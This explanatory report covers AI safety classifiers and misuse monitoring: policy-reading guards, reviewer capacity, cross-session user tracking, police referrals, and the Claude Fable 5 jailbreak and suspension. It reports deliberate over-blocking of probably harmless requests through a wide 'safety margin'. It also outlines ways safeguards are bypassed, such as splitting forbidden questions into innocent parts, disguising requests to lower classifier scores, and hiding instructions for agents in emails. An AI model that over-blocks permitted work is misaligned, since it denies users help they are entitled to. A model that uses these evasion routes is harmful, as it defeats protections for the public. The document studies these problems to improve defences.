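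Mo and colleagues introduced the five areas one at a time. Single filters that they fine-tuned on each new area in turn became worse at naming the right category of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy. But the comparison seems to give RouteGuard an advantage, because its router was retrained on a sample of 20% of the data from all areas, while the single filters were apparently trained only on the newest area each time. The researchers did not compare RouteGuard with the natural alternative, a single filter that is also trained on some old data during each update.

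When all the training data was available from the start, splitting the filter into specialists helped only slightly. The largest version of RouteGuard averaged an F1 score of 71.0 across 15 categories of harm, compared with 70.5 for the best single filter. On conversations from sources that neither had seen in training, RouteGuard was much better at naming the category of harm but only slightly better at deciding whether a conversation was harmful. Specialists made the biggest difference on AI agents, where a small specialist scored 94.4 and a single filter of the same size scored 80.6. A filter that judges only agents can learn rules that make little sense elsewhere, such as treating the deletion of an email as harmful if the user did not ask for it.

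Separate filters can limit forgetting, but someone still has to notice the new harm and collect examples of it. The router also has to learn when to use each new specialist filter, so it needs the sample of old data. Until it has learned this, it may classify an unfamiliar harm phrased in ordinary words as safe and not send it to any specialist.

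## Filters that read a written policy

Sangfor's pipeline and RouteGuard both store an operator's rules in a filter's weights, so adding a rule requires more training. A policy-reading guard instead receives the operator's written policy with each item and checks whether the item breaks it. To add a rule, the operator edits the policy, and the new rule applies from the next item on.

A conventional classifier learns from examples labelled under the policy and has to infer from them what is allowed, without access to the policy's text. Classifiers trained with Anthropic's constitution work the same way, since the company uses the constitution to generate the examples.

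### A new rule about doses

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot whose policy forbids diagnosing illnesses but allows general information about medicines. A pharmacist notices that the chatbot has been working out doses for individual children. The company adds a rule that forbids recommending a dose for a particular person but allows explaining what a leaflet means and why dose limits exist.

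The guard then checks two answers. In the first, a parent gave a child's weight and the chatbot replied with a dose of paracetamol syrup in millilitres. In the second, a user asked why the leaflet sets a daily maximum, and the chatbot explained that too much paracetamol damages the liver.

| Answer | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A dose for one child | Allowed | Violation |
| Why the leaflet sets a maximum | Allowed | Allowed |

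A guard that ignores the new rule passes both answers, and a guard that reacts to any mention of doses blocks both. Each classifies half the cases correctly under the new policy. A tester has to compare a guard's verdicts before and after the change to find out whether it applies the rule.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an openly available guard of this kind, in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The guard takes a policy and a message or conversation, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The operator chooses the form of the verdict, which can be just a 0 or 1, or can include the number of the broken rule.

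The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, the second-stage filter in OpenAI's own cascade. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on labelling tasks and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. When the company launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the guard received several policies at once and had to be right about all of them. The larger version was right about all of them on 46.3% of items and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the general model that the larger guard came from. Accuracy on individual policies is higher, because one mistake fails the whole item. If each item came with ten policies and mistakes were independent,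 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy.

On ToxicChat, the larger version had an F1 of 79.3, which is 3.5 points below the largest Qwen3Guard in loose mode and 10.4 points above it in strict mode. A conventionally trained guard can therefore score higher or much lower than one that reads a policy, depending on whether its threshold for flagging content happens to match the labellers'.

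OpenAI recommends its guard for new or changing harms, for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, and for operators who have few examples and can tolerate some delay. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than the guard, and may be worth the effort for complex risks.

The written reasoning helps staff see why a verdict was wrong, but OpenAI warns that it can misstate the policy. A guard that takes its instructions as text may also treat text in the item it is checking as further instructions. In one test, OpenAI used user messages to try to make the models say something their instructions forbade. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both somewhat less often than the models they came from. The test covered ordinary chat, which OpenAI does not recommend as a use for these models, so the rates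 could differ in classification.

### Arguing a case from the policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement among several roles, all of which an ordinary language model can play. The system first searches the policy documents for the passages closest in meaning to the answer under review. An "attacker" then argues from those passages that the answer breaks the rules or could lead to harm. A "defender" argues that it complies, that an exemption applies or that the information would be hard to misuse. After two rounds, a judge scores the policy breach and the practical danger, each from 1 to 3. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

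On this scale, an answer that plainly breaks a rule but poses little practical danger scores 3 + 1 = 4, which is borderline. That may suit a weapons policy, but a company with a strict rule about doses would probably want any clear breach to count as a violation.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on a policy nobody had tuned it for by replacing its safety documents with Wikipedia's vandalism policy and giving it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also got 90%, and the general model underlying both got 86%. A gap of four edits in 100 could easily be chance. Wikipedia's rules are also public, so they were probably in the model's training data.

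The researchers also used CourtGuard on 33 privacy and copyright cases, with passages from European law as the policy. A legal expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts and agreed with it on 31 of the cases. Seeing that reasoning and those verdicts makes agreement more likely than if the expert had decided each case alone.

CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy on eight collections of familiar harms, compared with 82% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 86% for WildGuard, which has fixed categories. CourtGuard's debate was therefore only slightly more accurate than a good trained classifier on harms the classifier already covered. It also needs about five model responses per item, and Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge the extra delay.

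### Whether verdicts follow the rules

The Wikipedia test used one policy throughout, so it could not show whether a guard changes its verdict when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an image test for this, called PolicyShiftBench. It pairs each of 265 images with seven or eight different sets of policies, for a total of 2,000 prompts. For example, one policy might allow nudity in medical teaching, while a family service's policy blocks all nudity. Nearly every image is acceptable under some sets and forbidden under others.

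To label the images consistently, the researchers had three models record facts about each one, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting. They took the majority answer for each fact and used a fixed formula to apply each policy to those facts. Their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of prompts that have the same image but opposite correct verdicts. A pair counts as correct only if the guard judges both prompts correctly.

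| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3 billion parameters) | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.08 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

GuardReasoner-VL and GPT-5.4 have almost the same F1 score, but GPT-5.4 handled about 14 times as many of the changes correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that recognising risky content and following a policy are different abilities. F1 also makes the guards look better than they are, because about half the prompts call for a block and a guard that blocked everything would score about 67. Random guessing would get both verdicts right on a quarter of the pairs, so GuardReasoner-VL's score of 3.2 suggests that it nearly always gave the same verdict whatever the policy.

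PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own model, learned from matched prompts in which the same image was allowed under one policy and blocked under another. Training penalised it unless it rated the image as less acceptable under the blocking policy. Without that penalty, its average F1 score was 59.2. Accuracy on policies unlike those in training matters most to a company that wants to enforce a really new rule. On such policies, PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 78.3%.

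Guards for text have similar trouble. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and checked whether the verdict changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed for custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. In the pharmacy example, such a guard might keep blocking children's doses after the company withdrew the rule.

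*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents trained on examples in which only the policy changed. The guard judged 89.3% of cases correctly on its developers' own test and 71.8% on DynaBench, a test from DynaGuard's developers. DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1% and 80.1% on the same two tests. Each guard did much better on its own developers' test, so neither seems to have learned to follow policies in general.

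### Vague rules and exceptions

Even a guard that follows its policy closely depends on how well the policy is written. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends defining key terms, listing what is and isn't allowed, and giving borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually". If the pharmacy's rule were that the chatbot should generally avoid dosage advice, the guard could reasonably block the explanation of the daily maximum, or allow the child's dose as an exception.

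In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared detailed rules with short descriptions of each category on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. On 1,000 random posts, the best model had an F1 score of 60, compared with 22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. That is a large improvement, but the sample contained only 27 harmful posts. The model caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

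Two wordings of the same rule can also produce different verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a policy without changing its meaning, and up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the changes that came from rerunning the same test. A deliberately more lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the right direction. The models were therefore following the policy, though its phrasing also had some effect. Rewording caused no such extra changes in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they tested.

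Models have more trouble with policies that contain exceptions. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the whole list right in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, 2.0% when some rules modified others, and 0.2% when the policy used invented concepts. GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% in the same three conditions. This test is harder than deciding whether to block a conversation, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and a filter needs to find only one of them to block it.

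Asking gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already picked out, raised the 2.0% to 42.3%. Each policy has about 29 rules, so this takes about 29 checks instead of one. A pharmacy that added exceptions for hospital staff, emergencies and doses copied from the leaflet might do better with a short, separate policy for each group of users.

### Speed, delay and cost

A written rule removes the retraining time, but not the time it takes to notice the problem. In the earlier example of a jailbreak with 20 users a day, replacing 20 hours of retraining with two hours of rule-writing would prevent about 15 uses. That is about a fifth of all uses if the company notices within a day, but less than a twentieth if it takes two weeks to notice.

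The company can also shorten the review by running the new policy over stored conversations before it goes live. OpenAI's guide suggests this as a way to find definitions that are too broad. But even a guard that applied its written policy perfectly would pass every one of the children's doses until the pharmacist noticed them. Once someone notices a harm, the rule they write for it may still be poor. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which offers ready-written policies, says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules.

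Guards that write out their reasoning are slow, and operators pay for every word. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of guards, lists the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. If the policy has 500 tokens, the exchange 300 and the reasoning another 300, one check costs

$$\frac{800 \times 0.07 + 300 \times 0.30}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.00015.$$

A billion checks a day would cost about $146,000 a day. If a cheap first filter sent only 5.5% of traffic to the guard, as Anthropic's probe does, the guard would cost about $8,000 a day. OpenAI also runs a cheap filter first, but still reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

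However, the first filter can delay the effect of a new rule. If it detects only weapons and self-harm, it will not send the conversation about the child's dose to the guard, so the new rule will never be applied to it. The pharmacy would have to send all conversations about medicines to the guard, or train the first filter to recognise them.

Li and colleagues reduced the delay by training a guard to reason in ten internal steps without writing them out. It ran about 11 times as fast as a small model that wrote out its reasoning. The guard still lists the rules it flags an item for breaking, but staff can no longer read the reasoning behind its verdict.

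### Labelling data for a faster classifier

A company can enforce a new rule immediately with a guard that reads the written policy. It can also use that guard to label training data for a faster classifier that will replace it.

Pharmacists would first label a few hundred answers, and the pharmacy would revise the rule until the guard's labels matched theirs closely enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a model must meet a minimum standard on expert-labelled items before anyone relies on its labels. The guard would then label a large number of stored conversations. At the price above, 30,000 labels would cost less than $5, and delay would hardly matter because no user would be waiting.

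The choice of conversations matters more than the price. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rule and the guard wrongly flags 1.5% of the rest. A random sample of 30,000 would contain about three real violations and 450 false flags, so a classifier trained on the guard's labels would learn what a violation looks like mostly from mistakes. The pharmacy should select conversations that mention medicines and amounts, add artificial examples that break the rule and others that don't, and have pharmacists check the flagged items. It should also set aside some expert-labelled answers for testing, because a test based on the guard's own labels would not reveal errors the classifier had copied from the guard.

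Once the small classifier passes that test, it can screen all traffic and send doubtful cases to the guard. If the rule changes again, the company can edit the policy, and the guard can enforce the new version while the company relabels the same conversations and retrains the classifier. Until it is retrained, the classifier must not clear items under the old rule, so the company would have to lower the classifier's threshold or send everything on that subject to the guard.

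Some operators might not need the second model if they use a small guard that can read a policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter guard on contradictory policies, so that memorising a single policy would not help it. They report that it matched or beat much larger models in seven areas of harm, and it runs on one consumer graphics card.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes using the labelled cases themselves as the filter. The system finds stored cases that closely resemble a new item and counts each one as a vote for its label. The operator can change the policy by relabelling cases, without changing the models. The pharmacy could relabel its stored answers about children's doses in an afternoon, but a new answer that resembled no stored case would get no votes.

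## What happens after a flag

A filter's decision usually covers one exchange, whichever method the filter uses. The person who sent a flagged request can open a new conversation and try again, so the company still has to decide what to do about them.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence on ChatGPT. Flags come from automatic tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If investigators find an "imminent and credible" risk to others, OpenAI notifies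 the police, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

### How many flags people can read

OpenAI's post does not say how many reviewers the company has or how long they spend on each flag, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose a service raises 100,000 flags a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The work takes

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 2}{60} \approx 3{,}333 \text{ hours a day},$$

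or about 417 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends with people who work five days a week, the company would need about 583, before allowing for breaks, training or holidays.

A small shortage of staff soon creates a long queue. With 400 reviewers on shift, the team clears 96,000 flags a day and leaves 4,000 unread. After a month the backlog is 120,000, and a new flag waits more than a day to be read.

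The company can also start from the staff it has and work back to a threshold. If $R$ reviewers each work $H$ minutes a day and spend $m$ minutes on a flag, and the service handles $N$ harmless exchanges a day, the false-positive rate has to satisfy

$$f \leq \frac{RH}{mN}.$$

If 417 reviewers have to cover a billion exchanges, the filter can flag at most 0.01% of them. That is a fifth of the rate in the earlier illustration, and a company that raises its threshold to get down to it will catch less harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also treat review capacity as a limit when they compare monitors for AI agents. They allow each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions, which is reasonable for comparing monitors but far too high for a large service. At that rate, a million harmless sessions would keep all 417 reviewers busy for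 a day.

The work would also be monotonous. If one flag in 500 is correct, a reviewer who reads 240 flags per shift sees a real case about once every two days, and could easily dismiss it out of habit.

Grouping flags by account helps with both problems. If the 100,000 flags came from 20,000 accounts, and a reviewer needed four minutes to read each account's flags together, the work would fall to about 1,333 hours, or 167 reviewers. Reviewers would also see patterns they would miss by reading flags separately. Otherwise the company has to raise fewer false flags or respond to some flags without waiting for a person.

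### OpenAI's child-protection tools

OpenAI announced measures of both kinds on 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. One is an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hash-matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, while the classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse and separately flags images that AI may have generated. OpenAI built it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hub for such material, and offers it free to vetted organisations.

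According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from images uploaded by users that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct ($1/0.52 \approx 1.9$). In the staffing illustration, the same improvement would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 417 to 217. Reviewers would also see many fewer private images that show no abuse. But the estimate only compares the new tool with the old one, so it doesn't show how many abusive images both miss.

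Three companies tested the classifier separately and measured different things. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is the only catch rate among the three figures and doesn't cover other types of image.

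OpenAI also published error rates by race, age and sex. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this a rare step in the field. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so it missed images in the first group 2.5 to 4 times as often. Even careful reviewers can't correct this, because the missed images never reach them. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the gap may differ in real use if the test images don't represent it well, and that other developers publish no comparable figures. They argue that organisations need such figures to set thresholds and decide when to involve people.

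The other measure is a graduated response in ChatGPT. When a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that covers the consequences and sources of help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

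A 24-hour pause does much less damage than a permanent ban if the flag was wrong, so a company can justify a pause on weaker evidence. It also gives reviewers some time, though an appeal that takes two days won't help much because the pause will already have ended.

OpenAI is introducing a similar measure for violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

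### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about two a day, or one for every six million of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

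OpenAI could make the same number of referrals whether it detected dangerous users well or badly. If 250 users were planning violence that quarter and 180 of the 200 referrals concerned them, OpenAI would have found 72% of the dangerous users and reported 20 harmless ones. If 5,000 users were planning violence and only 40 referrals concerned them, it would have found less than 1% and reported 160 harmless people. A higher count next quarter would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from more violence, more users, better detection or a lower bar for reporting.

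OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports. One is about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing, over two months of conversations, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. These dates place the arrest around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so this referral was not among the 200 that OpenAI counted for that quarter.

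The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

Reports of child abuse go through a different channel and are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. NCMEC reviews them and sends them to the police. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or image, so this total is not a count of offenders either.

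### What one exchange cannot reveal

The farmer's conversations continued for two months, and some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites fraudsters who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, and only the whole series of requests looked suspicious.

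Repeated probing is easier to notice, but only if someone counts the attempts together, including those from the user's other accounts. A filter that keeps no record of past requests can't distinguish one user trying 40 versions of a forbidden request from 40 users who each made one doubtful request.

The simplest remedy is to judge the conversation as a whole. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a monitor that tracks how far a conversation has drifted from its starting point, how much sensitive information it has accumulated and whether the model's refusals are weakening. When the combined score gets too high, the operator can show a warning, slow the user down or log the conversation for review.

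The monitor was tested on 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless conversations, each three messages long. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, was 0.919, where guessing would give 0.5. But a small version of Qwen3Guard that read the whole conversation scored 0.997. Giving an existing guard the full text may therefore be enough for short conversations, but it takes a lot of compute when the evidence is spread over hundreds of conversations.

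### Adding up evidence about a user

Brown and colleagues tested a method for long histories that needs less computation. They split biology questions that well-protected models refuse into innocent-looking parts. For comparison, they did the same with questions on similar subjects that the models normally answer. Llama Guard 3, trained further on examples of these attacks, had an AUC of 0.76 when it scored each part separately, compared with 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks.

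The researchers then kept each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 out of as many as 400, and had a model judge them together. This raised Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the extra evidence seems to help mainly when the model can work out how the requests relate. An attacker who mixed in many harmless requests could still drive up the false-positive rate of every monitor they tested.

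Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what the system has given a user, on the grounds that people can easily disguise what they want. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system combines the marks $v_1, \dots, v_n$ from a user's sessions into one record:

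$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n.$$

The symbol $\lor$ means that a component counts as present once any session has produced it. If an attack has four components and three sessions give 1000, 0000 and 1010, the record is 1010, or two components out of four. The system flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components an attack needs. Neither harmless sessions nor repeated components change the record.

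Isak and Dressman compared this method with two others, using the same language model for all three.

| What the monitor judges | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0 |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8 |
| Components from all sessions (Magnet) | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0 |

Most of the gain comes from looking across sessions at all. The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases in which the three methods caught 75, 121 and 126 attacks, a difference of only five between the last two.

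On the same reading, Magnet wrongly flagged six of the harmless cases, or 3.6%. At that rate, a million harmless accounts would produce 36,000 flags, and for each one someone would have to read the user's history rather than a single exchange. The rate for ordinary users is probably lower, because some of the harmless cases were failed attacks.

A record that never forgets has another problem, which is that harmless users slowly fill it too. Suppose an attack needs three components, and each of a web developer's sessions has a 1% chance of producing any given one for ordinary reasons. If the chances are independent, the probability that the developer has all three after $n$ sessions is

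$$\left(1 - 0.99^n\right)^3,$$

which is about 0.09% after 10 sessions and 25% after 100. The company could delete old marks, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to expire.

Magnet covers only attacks that experts have described in advance. Isak and Dressman tested it on two kinds of harm, with one account per attacker. They suggest connecting several accounts through payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses. These details also let a company identify people, and a family or an office may share some of them.

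It is even harder to tell when a long task becomes harmful. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on agents' work sessions, and those that judged the agent's actions detected harmful tasks split into parts with an AUC of 0.95. But every monitor was poor at raising its first flag after the agent's first harmful step and before the attack was complete. A late flag can still justify closing an account, but closing it won't recover stolen data.

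The same tests included sessions in which a malicious instruction reached the agent through a tool, for example hidden in an email. Suspending every account with a harmful session would punish users who were victims of such attacks, so someone has to establish where the instruction came from before acting against the account.

### Privacy, logs and reports to the police

All of these methods require the provider to keep some record of its users. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace requests to a stable account, so users lose some of the privacy of separate conversations. This can improve detection substantially. In Isak and Dressman's test, looking across sessions caught about 30 more of every 100 attacks. But if one user in a million is an attacker, the provider has to keep records on 100 million people to catch those 30.

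The log's retention period also matters. A log that covers 30 days, as on Fable, would have held only about half of the Brazilian farmer's conversations at any one time.

Once a company has stored conversations, others can demand them. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026, content requests rose to 146, and requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. ChatGPT also gained users over that period, and the requests are few compared with its audience, but OpenAI could not hand over conversations it had not kept. Stored conversations are also exposed to theft and to snooping by employees. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information and work within secure systems.

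The argument for reporting users to the police is strongest when only the company's reviewers know about a plan, because refusing to help someone who intends to kill a child does not protect the child. The argument against it is that people also say violent things to a chatbot in fiction, in anger or because they want help with frightening thoughts. If they expect a police visit, some will stop talking, and the company will lose both the warning and the chance to point them towards support.

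A mistaken report also does far more damage than a mistaken refusal. Under the earlier rule for choosing a threshold, a company that considers a missed attack ten times as bad as a wrongful report should contact the police only when the probability of an attack exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10} \approx 9\%.$$

The company in the earlier example refused requests at 1 in 10,000. Evidence that is more than enough for a refusal can therefore be much too weak for a referral, which is a good reason to have investigators review a case between refusal and referral.

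Privacy and fairness to the accused can also conflict. The farmer's lawyer wants OpenAI to disclose more, objecting that it gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a court can't tell whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or ignoring repeated attempts to calm him down.

A company could reduce the risk by storing less. With a method like Magnet, it could in principle delete each conversation after recording its components, so that a thief or a government would find only a row of ones and zeros. But then a reviewer could not check the conversation before a ban, and a user who appealed could not cite it as evidence.

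## Two public tests of response speed: Claude Fable 5 and Grok

Sangfor needs 16 to 24 hours to retrain its filter after its staff confirm a threat, but it does this work privately. In 2026, two other companies had to repair their safeguards under scrutiny from governments and the press. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way past the filters on Claude Fable 5, a US government order led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide for 19 days. In January, users of the social network X were getting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. xAI kept the service running while it added restrictions.

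### What Anthropic released in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. That day it also gave Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it.

The cybersecurity filter covered exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It was also meant to stop other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines on it (The Hacker News, 2026). In a test with the filter set to block requests outright, Fable made no progress on such tasks, but nobody in that test tried to evade the filter.

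The biology filter was so broad that most biology questions went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was a test on a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them to do this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

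Testers tried to break the filters before the launch. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said at launch that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

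The company also reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure includes fallbacks that the filter was right to trigger, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of exchanges, independently of each other, it would interrupt about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges and about 5% of sessions with 100. The rate for specialists, such as security engineers, can also be much higher than the average, as with the virologist in the earlier illustration.

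### The safety margin

Many of these interruptions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

A wider margin catches more harmful requests that look ambiguous, and it also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a disguise lowers a request's score from $s$ to $s - \delta$. The request gets past a filter with threshold $t$ only if

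$$\delta \geq s - t.$$

A request to build a chain of exploits might score 0.95. If the threshold is 0.7, the disguise has to lower the score by 0.25. If Anthropic widens the margin by lowering the threshold to 0.3, the disguise has to lower the score by 0.65.

A request to look for flaws in the user's own code might score 0.4. The filter allows it at the higher threshold but blocks it at the lower one, where a disguise that lowers the score by only 0.1 would get it through. A wide margin makes small jailbreaks more common because it blocks many requests that need very little disguise to pass. Anthropic classes these jailbreaks as minor, since the user obtains something that was probably harmless, and distinguishes them from universal jailbreaks and from narrow ones that unlock a single harmful behaviour.

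Anthropic later published the categories that the cybersecurity filter was meant to separate:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
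| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, so a legitimate request can be word for word the same as a criminal one. A text classifier cannot establish who is asking or whether they have authorisation. A better classifier could reduce mistaken blocks on debugging, but it would not solve this problem for penetration testing.

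### Three days from launch to shutdown

A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny made the first public claim of a bypass almost immediately, and Anthropic disputed it. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* treated only the claim and the denial as confirmed, so it is unclear whether Pliny had reached anything dangerous. At the end of June, Anthropic said that every jailbreak reported so far had been minor.

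On 12 June, Amazon engineers gave the US Commerce Department a report on a different bypass, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

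Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later said that Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

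The company then tested other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If these results are right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. Opus 4.8, which handled Fable's blocked requests, stayed available throughout.

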